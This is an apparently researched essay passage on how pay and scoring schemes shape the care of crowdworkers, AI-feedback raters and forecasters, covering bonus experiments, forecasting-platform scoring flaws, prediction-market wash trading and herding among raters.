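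The size of the bonus also mattered. With the standard at 75%, a 5-cent bonus made no difference, while 50 cents and $1 both helped, though the second 50 cents added less than the first. On average, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues use this to explain the earlier experiments. They say Shaw and colleagues offered too little for any effect to appear, and Yin and colleagues started at a level where paying more could add only a little.

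The explanation fits Shaw and colleagues' 3 cents well, but it is less convincing for Yin and colleagues. Their smallest bonus was four times the fee but only 4 cents, less than the 5 cents that had no effect on the proofreaders. It was "large" only if workers judge a bonus relative to the fee rather than by what it will buy. That may well be true, given the evidence of anchoring, but no experiment here tests it directly.

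Ho and colleagues then asked workers to judge whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. To stop the better-paid version from attracting different people, they first paid workers 5 cents to agree to hear about future tasks. They then randomly assigned 800 of those workers to four offers, and each worker could see only their own. Workers offered $1.50 got more pairs right than workers offered 50 cents. Those who accepted 50 cents and then learned of an unexpected extra dollar did no better than those who knew about the $1.50 from the start. Workers offered 50 cents plus $1 for getting 80% right got more right than any other group. In the proofreading task, the accuracy bonus had only matched the unconditional dollar, so its advantage over paying more seems to vary with the task.

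### Fixed pay and the fear of rejection

The unconditional dollar improved the proofreading, even though in the standard economic model a payment that workers will receive anyway gives them no reason to try harder. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that workers don't regard a fixed fee as certain. They know that requesters can reject poor work, and they have to guess how poor it must be to get rejected.

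Promising workers payment for finding just one mistake tested this idea, because it removed most of the risk of rejection. Workers given this promise found fewer mistakes than those without it. The difference was 1.5 mistakes among workers with no bonus and 1.3 among those who got the unconditional dollar.

Ho and colleagues write the worker's expected gain from work of quality *q* as

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{fee}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

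where *p* is the fee, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is what the effort costs the worker. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. If the fee is certain, the first term doesn't depend on *q*, and without a bonus the worker does whatever costs least effort. If better work seems to make the fee safer, a higher fee is a reason to do better work.

For example, suppose a worker can either skim an article or read it carefully, and values the extra effort of careful reading at 30 cents. The worker guesses that a requester would accept skimmed work 70% of the time and careful work 95% of the time. The chance of earning an accuracy bonus is 20% after skimming and 60% after careful reading. These numbers are invented.

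| Offer | What careful reading adds to expected pay | Worth 30 cents of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| 50-cent fee, certain | 0 cents | No |
| 50-cent fee, may be rejected | 12.5 cents | No |
| The same, plus a 5-cent accuracy bonus | 14.5 cents | No |
| $1.50 fee, may be rejected | 37.5 cents | Yes |
| 50-cent fee, may be rejected, plus a $1 accuracy bonus | 52.5 cents | Yes |

Workers differ in how much extra money would make careful reading worth the effort. Someone who needs only 10 cents would read carefully for the ordinary fee but not for a guaranteed one. Averaged over many different workers, the numbers in the table reproduce the main pattern in the experiments, in which a guarantee lowers quality, a tiny bonus does almost nothing, and a higher fee or a large accuracy bonus raises quality.

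The model may also explain why higher fees did not improve the work in Mason and Watts's experiment. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions gave workers a good idea of what work would be accepted, so a higher fee did not give them more to worry about. This is a guess, since neither team tested it by varying the instructions.

One of Ho and colleagues' results doesn't fit the model well. Under the model, an unconditional dollar should have made no difference, because the fee was practically certain. Yet their figures imply that among workers with the promise, those who also got the dollar found about 1.5 more mistakes than those who didn't. Perhaps workers didn't entirely trust the promise, or they tried harder because the pay was generous, as data-entry workers on high flat wages did in an experiment that Hong and colleagues cite. The image task rules out an effect of pleasant surprise,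 but not of gratitude for good pay.

Mao and colleagues found independent evidence that workers worry about rejection. They let Mechanical Turk workers stop a task whenever they liked and asked them why they had stopped. Many said they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some feared for their approval rating and would do only a little work for an unfamiliar requester until they knew how strict the requester was. Others didn't want to submit bad data.

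Most fixed fees therefore pay partly for quality, as long as workers believe that somebody might check their work. This also applies to AI feedback when a firm such as Mindrift pays only for tasks that pass a quality check. How careful the fee makes raters depends on what they think the check will catch.

### Tasks where more effort doesn't help

Ho and colleagues also tested the $1 accuracy bonus on two transcription tasks and found no clear improvement on either. In one, 220 workers typed out two handwritten passages, and some were offered the dollar for getting 90% of the words right. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% right, so there was little room to improve. On the harder passage, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

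In the other task, Ho and colleagues asked 400 workers to type out ten short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers had plenty of room to improve, since those not offered a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right. Offering $1 for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no significant difference, probably because listening again often doesn't help someone make out a word they missed the first time.

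Economists call a task effort-responsive if more time or care produces better answers. In an earlier review of 74 papers on laboratory experiments, Camerer and Hogarth found that performance pay helped with such tasks, including memory, clerical work and problem solving. Workers in Ho and colleagues' experiments found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent proofreading, and gave 0.17 more correct answers for each extra minute they spent on the image pairs. On the handwriting and accented speech tasks, workers who took longer did no better.

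They therefore recommend that requesters run a pilot test before paying for accuracy. The requester gives the task to a few workers for a fixed fee and plots the time each one spent against the quality of their work. If the slower workers do clearly better, a bonus may be worth its cost. If they don't, the money would probably be better spent on finding more able workers or changing the task.

The test is cheap, but it can mislead. Workers decide for themselves how long to take, so the slow ones may be more conscientious people who would do better at any speed. The test can also fail to show that effort matters on a task if the most able workers are both faster and more accurate. Ho and colleagues base the rule on just four tasks, two where the bonus worked and two where it didn't.

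In AI feedback, more effort probably helps raters check a dosage claim against a reference, but it may not help them choose the kinder of two condolence letters. But the pilot needs a measure of quality, so it is easiest to run on items with known answers, where an accuracy bonus is also easiest to pay.

In *You Get What You Pay For*, Robertson and Yoon (2019) gave ten questions to 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, 250 on each of four pay schemes. Four questions required some mathematics, and the other six required little more than careful reading. The table shows the average gain in correct answers over workers who earned a flat 50 cents.

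| Pay | Gain on 4 maths questions | Gain on 6 reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25, plus 10 cents per correct answer | +0.39 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| $1.50 flat | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.59 |
| $1.25, plus 10 cents per correct answer | +0.42 | +0.63 |

Accuracy bonuses mainly improved the maths, and higher flat pay mainly improved the reading. This may be because people know when they are stuck on a sum and can decide whether 10 cents is worth the effort. Someone who has misread a question usually doesn't know it, so they don't know to slow down to earn the bonus.

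The difference could also come from who took part. Robertson and Yoon posted the four schemes on different days and told workers the pay before they accepted, so the $1.50 offer may have attracted more careful people. Adjusting for age, gender, education and income hardly changed the results, but the adjustment didn't include carefulness. Employers also advertise their rates in practice, and attracting better workers is a good reason to pay more, but that is a different effect from getting better work from existing workers.

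Robertson and Yoon's timings are a further problem for the pilot test. The groups paid 50 cents, $1.50, and the lower fee with bonuses all averaged between 6.5 and 6.75 minutes, although their scores differed by up to three quarters of a question. People can concentrate harder without taking longer, and a plot of time against quality will not show that extra effort.

### One job paid by the item, the mark and the minute

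Mao and colleagues compared the two pay schemes that AI raters most often work under, pay per task and pay for time, which none of the experiments above did. They used a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers help astronomers look for planets around other stars. A volunteer sees a graph of a star's brightness over about 35 days and draws a box around any dip that might be a planet passing in front. Noise often hides or imitates these dips, so people both miss real ones and mark false ones. The researchers knew the right answers because the project's astronomers had added artificial planet dips to some of the graphs, and the rest had no known planet dips.

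Mao and colleagues divided 356 Mechanical Turk workers at random between three pay schemes, none of which depended on accuracy. In a pilot, workers paid for each dip they marked drew far more boxes than the volunteers had and made almost $11 an hour, with some making over $30. They therefore lowered the rates until all three schemes paid roughly $5 an hour. In the table, precision is the share of marked dips that were real, and recall is the share of real dips that workers marked.

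| | Volunteers | 1.97 cents per mark | 3.31 cents per graph | 8 cents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per graph | 50 | 28 | 21 | 35 |
| Marks per graph | 1.25 | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Precision | 65.6% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 51.8% | 48.5% | 45.4% | 49.7% |
| Average hourly earnings | None | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 |

Workers paid per graph were the fastest and missed the most planets. Those paid per minute spent over 60% longer on each graph and did better on both measures. Some of the extra time was idle, as one would expect when people are paid by the minute. The software detected no activity for 15% of their time, compared with 10% for workers paid per graph. But even without the idle time, they looked at each graph for about 50% longer.

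Workers paid per mark reported many more dips, and their precision was significantly worse than that of workers paid per minute at nearly every level of difficulty. Mao and colleagues suspect that people honestly "see" more dips in an ambiguous graph when each one earns them money, so the extra marks need not have been cheating. The same could happen to safety testers who are paid only when a chatbot misbehaves.

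The groups differed most on the hardest graphs, where workers paid per graph had by far the worst recall. Their precision also fell the most as difficulty rose. The volunteers' accuracy fell less with difficulty than anyone else's. Some of the volunteers were very keen amateur astronomers. They also used a different version of the software, with extra questions that make their time of 50 seconds hard to compare with the other groups' times.

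At these speeds, the better work also cost more, at about 4.6 cents a graph under pay per minute compared with 3.3 cents under pay per graph. For the same money, an employer could get roughly 40% more looks from the faster workers by showing some graphs to two people. That might not find more planets, because both people could miss the same ones, which Mao and colleagues didn't test. If hurried workers all overlook the faint dips, a second look would add little.

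Mao and colleagues also set limits that kept workers from exploiting the rules. Nobody could spend less than five seconds on a graph, mark more than eight dips in one, or stay inactive for more than three minutes. All the workers were new to the task and could work for an hour at most. The difference in results between paying per graph and paying per minute might be larger over months of work with looser controls, or smaller if a platform dismissed people whose answers were often wrong.

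### What workers say about bonuses, rushing and instructions

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked Mechanical Turk workers about their pay and kept 148 usable responses. Of these workers, 73% said a bonus would make them put in more effort, and 49% said the same of higher pay. The survey did not measure actual effort, but the responses agree with Ho and colleagues' finding that bonuses and higher pay can both help.

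Some workers added that a bonus from an unknown requester means little, because the requester may pay it late or not at all. In terms of Ho and colleagues' model, a worker with such doubts thinks the bonus is unlikely however good the work is. A platform with a history of disputed payments would then need to offer more to get the same care.

One worker told Huang and colleagues that extremely high pay causes rushing, because everyone tries to finish as many tasks as possible before other workers use up the batch. Huang and colleagues also conclude that very high pay attracts spammers, who push attentive workers to hurry. They don't report how common rushing is, and the evidence for it is essentially that one comment, but the reasoning is sound for any platform where tasks are first come, first served. The incentive to rush comes mainly from the tasks a worker could miss, rather than the fee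 for the current one. A worker who takes an extra minute loses more when the next task is worth $2 than when it is worth 5 cents, and the loss is permanent if the tasks are about to run out. AI raters, who often wait unpaid for tasks, have the same reason to hurry when some appear.

Setting a minimum time per task to prevent rushing can slow workers down without making them read more. Workers told Huang and colleagues that they often do something else until the time is up.

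Clearer instructions may do more. In the same survey, 32% of workers said that how hard a task is to understand affects their effort. They often found subjective ratings confusing, and 69% said that knowing the purpose of a confusing question would have helped. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) argue in *Better pay, clearer guidance* that AI developers have a financial interest in both, because better annotation can produce better AI systems. They compare rules, which spell out what counts as what, with broader standards, which leave more to the annotator's judgement, and they want developers to test their instructions before relying on them.

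Telling raters how to judge an item is different from telling them how little work will pass. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders knew exactly what to look for in every version of the task, but they found fewer mistakes when they also knew that finding one was enough to pass.

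## What do forecasting platforms show about rewarding participation?

The crowdsourcing researchers already knew the right answers because someone had planted the spelling mistakes and artificial planets. Forecasting platforms ask people for the probability of an event, such as a government falling before June, and then wait to see whether it happens. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowd's forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

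Researchers can compare what a forecasting platform rewards with which forecasters were right, a check nobody could run on a million preference labels. Most forecasters earn no wage but compete for points, a place on a leaderboard and sometimes prize money. Several platforms have awarded these partly for taking part.

### A score that rewards honesty

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

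$$\text{Brier score} = (y - x)^2$$

Here *y* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *p* but is free to enter any *y*. The score to expect is

$$p(1-y)^2 + (1-p)y^2 = p(1-p) + (y-p)^2$$

The forecaster can change only the last term, which is smallest when *y* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for entering 70%, and 0.25 for entering either 50% or 90%. A proper scoring rule is one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true belief.

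Some scoring rules look natural but are not proper, such as awarding forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, one of the best-known forecasting sites, shows the fault with a fair die. Someone who enters the true 17% chance of a six scores 0.72 points on average, while someone who enters 5% scores 0.80. Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is proper and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

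These guarantees apply to one question at a time. To rank people, a platform has to combine their scores from many questions, and *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that the usual ways of combining them bring back bad incentives.

### Averages reward skipping

A forecaster who knows the true probability *p* and reports it honestly can expect a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance and 0.25 for a coin toss. Even this forecaster should therefore expect a poor score on an uncertain question.

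Now suppose that the platform ranks people by their average score, and a forecaster has averaged 0.16 so far. Since 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% has an expected score worse than 0.16, so the forecaster should skip it. After ten questions at 0.16, correctly forecasting 50% on one coin toss would worsen the average to 0.168. Any forecast between 40% and 60% is certain to worsen the average, because even the best possible score in that range is worse than 0.16.

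Sempere and Lawsen acknowledge that skipping some questions may help if forecasters spend their time where their work is more useful. But the people who asked the uncertain questions still need answers, and scoring forecasters by their average discourages the best ones from answering. Mercor warns of a similar effect under per-task pay, where raters skip hard items.

Some platforms use a relative score, which subtracts the average score of the other forecasters on the same question. Forecasting a coin toss then no longer puts a forecaster at a disadvantage, because everyone does badly on it. But forecasters now have a reason to avoid questions on which the crowd is already confident. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, entering 0% gains well under a hundredth of a point. Good forecasters average about 0.05 better than the crowd, according to Sempere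 and Lawsen, so being right about this question would make their average worse.

### Totals reward copying

A platform can discourage forecasters from skipping questions by ranking them on their total score, because an unanswered question adds nothing to it. But a forecaster who knows nothing about a question can then gain by entering the crowd's average.

Let the other forecasts be *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub>, with average *ȳ*. A copier's relative score is

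$$(\bar{y}-x)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x)^2$$

The Brier score is a convex function of the forecast, meaning that its graph curves upwards. For any convex function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. The expression is therefore zero or negative, and negative is good. Expanding the squares gives its exact size:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x)^2 = (\bar{y}-x)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2$$

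The last term is the variance of the crowd's forecasts. The copier gains exactly that amount whatever happens, so copying pays best where people disagree most. Take three forecasts of 30%, 60% and 90%, whose average is 60%:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score of the three | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Brier score of someone who copies 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Copier's relative score | −0.06 | −0.06 |

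The copier beats the crowd by 0.06 either way, and abstaining would have earned zero. (Sempere and Lawsen also point out a cruder trick, which is to open puppet accounts and make bad forecasts from them, so that one's own look better by comparison.)

Copied forecasts add no information, and they make the crowd's average slower to reflect news. In a made-up example, 40 people think about a question, 60 copy them, and all 100 forecast 30%. News then makes the event 80% likely. If only the 40 update to 80%, the plain average rises to 50%. Platforms can limit this delay by giving recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does.

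Sempere and Lawsen also offer observations from practice, as opposed to what someone who cares only about the score should do. One of them, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that a newcomer who copied the community forecast on every question without thinking could reach the top 100 within a few months. At the time, Metaculus forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. Sempere and Lawsen also found in the records of leading users that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast, and had presumably climbed by answering a great many questions. This is only one person, and the prediction about newcomers is an expert's guess that nobody appears to have tested.

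Forecasting platforms also give reasons not to worry too much about rewarding volume. Copying the crowd's forecast all day is dull, and few people would keep doing it just for points. A new user who starts from the community forecast and adjusts it slightly may well improve it. Users who do this on hundreds of questions also get a lot of practice and may learn quickly. Rewarding volume could therefore produce better forecasters later, provided they see how their forecasts turned out.

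### A bonus for having a forecast in place

The company Good Judgment recruits its "Superforecasters" from its public site, Good Judgment Open. Sempere and Lawsen found that the site's rule for rewarding participation also rewarded false probabilities. The site weighted each Brier score by the share of the question's open period during which the forecaster had an active forecast. If a question resolved early, the site calculated that share from only the few weeks the question had been open.

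For example, a prime minister has a 10% chance of leaving office within two weeks and is otherwise certain to last the year. A forecast for those two weeks counts in full if the minister leaves, but for only 2/52 of the score if the minister stays. The forecaster therefore wants to minimise

$$0.1(1-y)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,y^2$$

The minimum is at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.035), or about 74%. Someone who believes 10% should enter 74%.

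On a real question about the prime minister of Thailand, the crowd's forecast started too high, which is consistent with this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone was exploiting the rule on purpose. They think it more likely that people learn from what the scoring rewards, or that those who happen to forecast in the rewarded way come to rank highest. Raters might also drift towards whatever pays without deciding to be careless.

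Good Judgment said it had known of the flaw and had raised it during the US intelligence research tournament that made its methods famous, but that the other participants had voted not to fix it. The platform its Superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule. Deciding the weights in advance fixes the flaw. Metaculus does this by giving everyone a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

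### Prizes for the top few

Tournaments often give prizes only to the leading forecasters. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that a single large prize attracts attention and is cheap to administer. But it leads forecasters to try to finish first rather than get the best expected score. Suppose two forecasters compete on one question, and the first thinks the event is 80% likely while the second thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she expects a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

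Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed such a contest in 2007, with two forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating each other. In their model, both typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on American college basketball, described doing something similar. He modelled the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the prizes. Witkowski and colleagues add that second-guessing rivals takes effort away from the forecast.

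Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five numerical questions, scored by Metaculus's rule at the time, to measure how much exaggeration helps a forecaster. A forecaster who knew the true odds and reported them honestly finished in the top three of about 30 players 13.5% of the time. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These were the best results from many distortions, so luck probably inflates the gains a little. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain answer to 0% or 100% at random reached the top five most often. Honest skilled forecasters reached it least often, behind even unskilled ones. The incentive to exaggerate weakens as the number of questions grows, because one lucky gamble then has less effect on the total score.

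Exaggeration may not harm the crowd's forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite later work by Lichtendahl and others, who found in one theoretical model that averaging strategically distorted forecasts works better than averaging honest ones. A plain average tends to be too cautious, and exaggeration makes it more extreme. Witkowski and colleagues reply that modern methods of combining forecasts correct for the caution anyway, and can make good use of honest reports.

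They also prove that no contest can always make honesty the strictly best policy if its rules pick the winner without any element of chance. Their remedy is a lottery. With two forecasters and a single question, it works as follows, where *R* is 1 minus the Brier score:

$$\text{chance of winning} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{rival}}}{2}$$

Because the chance of winning rises in step with a proper score, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The forecaster who believes 80%, facing a rival who enters 90%, has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 48.5% if she enters 100%. But even a clearly better forecaster wins little more than half the time, which is a weak reward for hard work. A version with a separate draw for each question almost always picks the most accurate person when there are many independent questions.

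Any contest based on relative accuracy also gives people a reason to withhold what they know. Metaculus once ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and after a thin first round the organisers required at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially when money was at stake, after realising it was better not to share. Half of Metaculus's top ten commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, though one commented on 60%. Writing comments also takes time, so competition may only partly explain why some forecasters comment so little.

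### What Metaculus changed

Metaculus replaced its old points in late 2023 with two scores based on the logarithmic scoring rule. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts. The site also began awarding medals for each score.

Baseline medals go to the forecasters with the highest total scores. Metaculus presented this as keeping an appealing feature of its old points, which rewarded people for sharing a greater number of accurate predictions. The reward for volume was therefore deliberate. Forecasters could also still earn decent scores by copying the community forecast at all times, according to the site's FAQ.

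The Peer medals are for people who prefer to concentrate on fewer questions. When Metaculus first ranked users by their plain average, the winners were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. When it set a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus then settled on counting anyone with fewer than 40 questions as having answered 40, with the missing ones scored at zero.

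This version penalised people for joining a question late. Someone with an average of +20 over 40 questions might forecast one more as well as usual, but only for the second half of its life. That question would score +10, because the first half counted as zero, and the average would fall to 19.8. Since 2024, Metaculus has divided the total by "coverage", the time a person's forecasts were standing, so a question forecast for half its life counts as half a question and the average stays at +20. Metaculus also lowered the minimum to 30 questions' worth of coverage.

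The incentive to skip questions remains above that minimum. Someone who has met the minimum and averages +20 will lower that average by answering a new question on which they expect only +5, even though the answer would beat the crowd. Below the minimum, the divisor is fixed at 30, so any answer better than the crowd's helps. Metaculus acknowledged in 2023 that the averages might discourage strategic users from answering some questions. It suggested letting people declare in advance which questions should count, but the current medal rules don't include that option.

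Metaculus changed its tournaments more thoroughly in March 2024. It now adds up each person's Peer scores, counting unanswered questions as zero, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Anyone who beats the others overall can therefore win something, unless their share is under $50, in which case it goes to higher scorers. This largely removes the contest for a few top places. Squaring still favours gambling when totals are small. A person with 10 points who takes an even bet on ending with 0 or 20 doubles their expected square from 100 to 200. For a person with 500 points, an even bet on ending with 490 or 510 raises it only from 250,000 to 250,100, and exaggerating forecasts loses enough points on average to outweigh that gain. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

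The tournament rules openly reward participation. They square each forecaster's total score, so doubling the total quadruples the forecaster's share before the others' scores are taken into account. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question. The current rules may also reward copying more than the old ones did. The old rules scored each forecast against the community forecast, so an exact copy scored zero. Peer scores compare it with the average forecaster's score, which the community forecast usually beats. The convexity proof also holds for logarithmic scores if the copier enters the crowd's mean. Metaculus shows a median, which has no such guarantee, but according to its FAQ, the median's Peer score is typically positive because the median is better than most of the forecasts that go into it.

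The site's main defence against copying is to hide the community forecast when a question opens, usually for two or three days and for weeks in some tournaments. People have to think for themselves during that time, but they can copy afterwards, and questions may stay open for months. Another idea was a leaderboard that counts only each person's last forecast before the community forecast becomes visible. This would prevent almost all copying, but it would remove the reward for updating forecasts, and the people who use the forecasts want them kept up to date.

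To encourage sharing, Metaculus gives medals for comments. It considered counting total upvotes, but thought this would bring in many weak comments. Averaging the upvotes would discourage people from writing at all. It chose the h-index, which academics use to rank researchers. A score of 5 requires five comments with at least five upvotes each, so neither many poor comments nor a single brilliant one earns much. The current Metaculus Cup (2026) also rewards the whole group by adding $2,500 to a prize pool of $5,000 if the community forecast beats a guest forecaster. That gives participants some reason to help one another, though they still compete for shares of the pool.

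Metaculus gives medals to the top 5% of each leaderboard and hopes forecasters will put them on their CVs. Sempere and Lawsen had warned that reputation can matter more than prize money, in which case spreading the money among more forecasters won't stop people from gambling for a high rank. The incentive to gamble is probably weak over a year with hundreds of questions, and stronger in a short tournament.

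### Paying people to trade

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 63 cents implies a probability of about 63%. Traders who are wrong lose money, which ought to discourage people who have no useful information. But exchanges want busy markets, so some pay people to trade.

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in its *Volume Incentive Program* notice (2023) that paying traders for volume would increase volume and make pricing more efficient. Under Kalshi's *Volume and Liquidity Incentive Program August 2025* (2025), traders share a pool of money in proportion to how much they trade. Kalshi caps each trader's payment at half a cent per contract to help avoid "price distortion caused by these Volume Incentives". Trades count only at prices between 3 and 97 cents, presumably because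 traders could otherwise build up volume on near-certain outcomes at almost no risk. Kalshi also says it monitors for fake trading.

Staff at the regulator, the CFTC, raised the same concern in August 2026. They warned that volume rewards with steep tiers or threshold bonuses can lead people to trade solely to hit a target, according to InGame. They said this raises the risk of wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves or a partner to make a market look busy. The warning is staff guidance under existing law, not a new rule, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*.

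An exchange can pay firms to keep offers open, which is more useful than volume because other traders then nearly always have someone to deal with. Kalshi (2026) gives the example of a firm that receives $100,000 a month for keeping offers to buy and sell at least $5,000 worth open for 95% of every hour, with prices no more than 0.1% apart. Kalshi was defending its market in crypto futures against accusations of wash trading, and it argued that these payments give no reason for fake trades because they don't depend on volume. That seems right. By the same reasoning, its volume programme on event contracts does give firms a reason to make fake trades, though the cap limits it.

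The best evidence of what happens when people expect a reward for volume comes from Polymarket, a crypto-based market. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from Columbia University and Barnard College first released in 2025, examines Polymarket's complete trading history from November 2022 to October 2025. Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't check identities, so one person could trade between many anonymous accounts, or "wallets", at little cost. Many users also expected Polymarket to launch a cryptocurrency and give free tokens to past traders, a plan it confirmed in October 2025.

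Wash traders and honest dealers both buy and sell rapidly, but wash traders mostly trade with each other, while dealers trade with everyone. Sirolly and colleagues therefore gave each wallet a starting score for how consistently it closed its positions. They then repeatedly blended that score with the scores of the wallets it traded with, until the scores stopped changing. They counted trades between two high-scoring wallets as likely wash trades.

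By this measure, wash trading made up nearly 25% of all volume and involved 14% of the 1.26 million wallets. It peaked at almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% in early October. It accounted for 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in crypto markets. Sirolly and colleagues emphasise that these are estimates, because the records don't prove who owned a wallet or what the owner intended. But they found clusters of wallets, some with tens of thousands of members, that sent money to each other directly or had similar display names and traded almost entirely among themselves. The expected tokens are a likely motive, but they couldn't separate the tokens' effect from that of the lack of fees and identity checks.

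Suspicious trading has continued. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) summarises a Wired report on $284 million of questionable trades on Ethiopia's election. The report also covers periods when 99.6% of the trading in a Romanian election market looked like wash trading. Polymarket told Wired that it had immediately flagged the Ethiopian trades, investigated and blocked the accounts, but it didn't explain why the trading had gone on for months.

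Yash Kanoria, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. It misleads people who take high volume as a sign that a price reflects a large crowd, and it can push a market up Polymarket's home page, which ranks markets by volume. The study doesn't test whether wash trading made prices less accurate. It may not have, because someone who sells to themselves at the going price doesn't have to move it, and outsiders who step into the trades tend to profit at the wash traders' expense. AI feedback lacks this protection because careless labels go into the training data along with careful ones.

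### Labels that never resolve

Forecasts can be checked against later events, so a forecaster who copies a mistaken crowd eventually loses points. Most preference labels cannot be checked this way, since no later event will show, for example, which of two condolence letters was kinder. Where the right answer can be looked up, an employer could pay raters by a proper scoring rule, as some researchers have done with people who judge AI answers. Otherwise, the easiest substitute is to compare each rater with other raters, but a rater who copies mistaken colleagues will pass that check.

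## When does pay lead raters to copy each other or a machine?

Employers who can't look up the right answer often give the same item to several raters and take the majority or the average. This works well as long as the raters make different mistakes. If nine raters are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no item, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 95% of the time. If eight of them copy the ninth, the employer still pays all nine, but the majority is right only 75% of the time.

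Most groups fall somewhere in between, and statisticians describe them by an effective number of raters. Suppose that *n* raters make errors with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The error of their average then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of *m* independent raters would have a variance of *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

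$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For ten raters with a correlation *ρ* of 0.3, the equivalent number of independent raters, *m*, is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7. Hiring more people barely helps, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. A thousand raters with the same correlation are worth about 3.3 independent ones.

Some of the correlation between raters' errors arises without copying, because a vague guideline or a well-written falsehood misleads careful people in the same way. Copying adds to it, and the employer may not notice, because ten identical labels look like confident agreement among ten independent raters.

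*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers sorted 3,177 fragments of scientific abstracts by their role, such as background or finding. The workers' labels were 81.5% accurate when combined by the best method, and GPT-4, now long outdated, scored 83.6%. Adding the workers' labels to GPT-4's raised accuracy to 87.5% with the best of eight methods, though most brought no gain. The combination could help because the workers and GPT-4 made different mistakes. The workers were better at recognising findings, and GPT-4 was better at everything else. If the workers had secretly asked GPT-4 for their answers, adding their labels would not have improved accuracy.

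Herding means giving the answer that others give, or are expected to give, instead of using one's own judgement. Raters may herd because they can see each other's answers or because their pay depends on agreeing. Raters who don't think about each other can still give the same answers if they all use the same AI tool to finish faster.

### Seeing what others answered

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, split 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing on the rest. They earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an answer within 10% of the truth, less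 for answers within 20% or 40%, and nothing for agreeing with each other.

When students could see other answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, or outside it, so the range became a worse guide to the truth. The students nevertheless became more confident.

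It was probably sensible for each student to move towards the others' answers, for the same reason that copying the crowd benefits people on forecasting platforms. If the spread of the answers shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the average person gets closer to the truth. But this harms anyone who consults the group, because the smaller spread makes the group's answer look more certain than it is.

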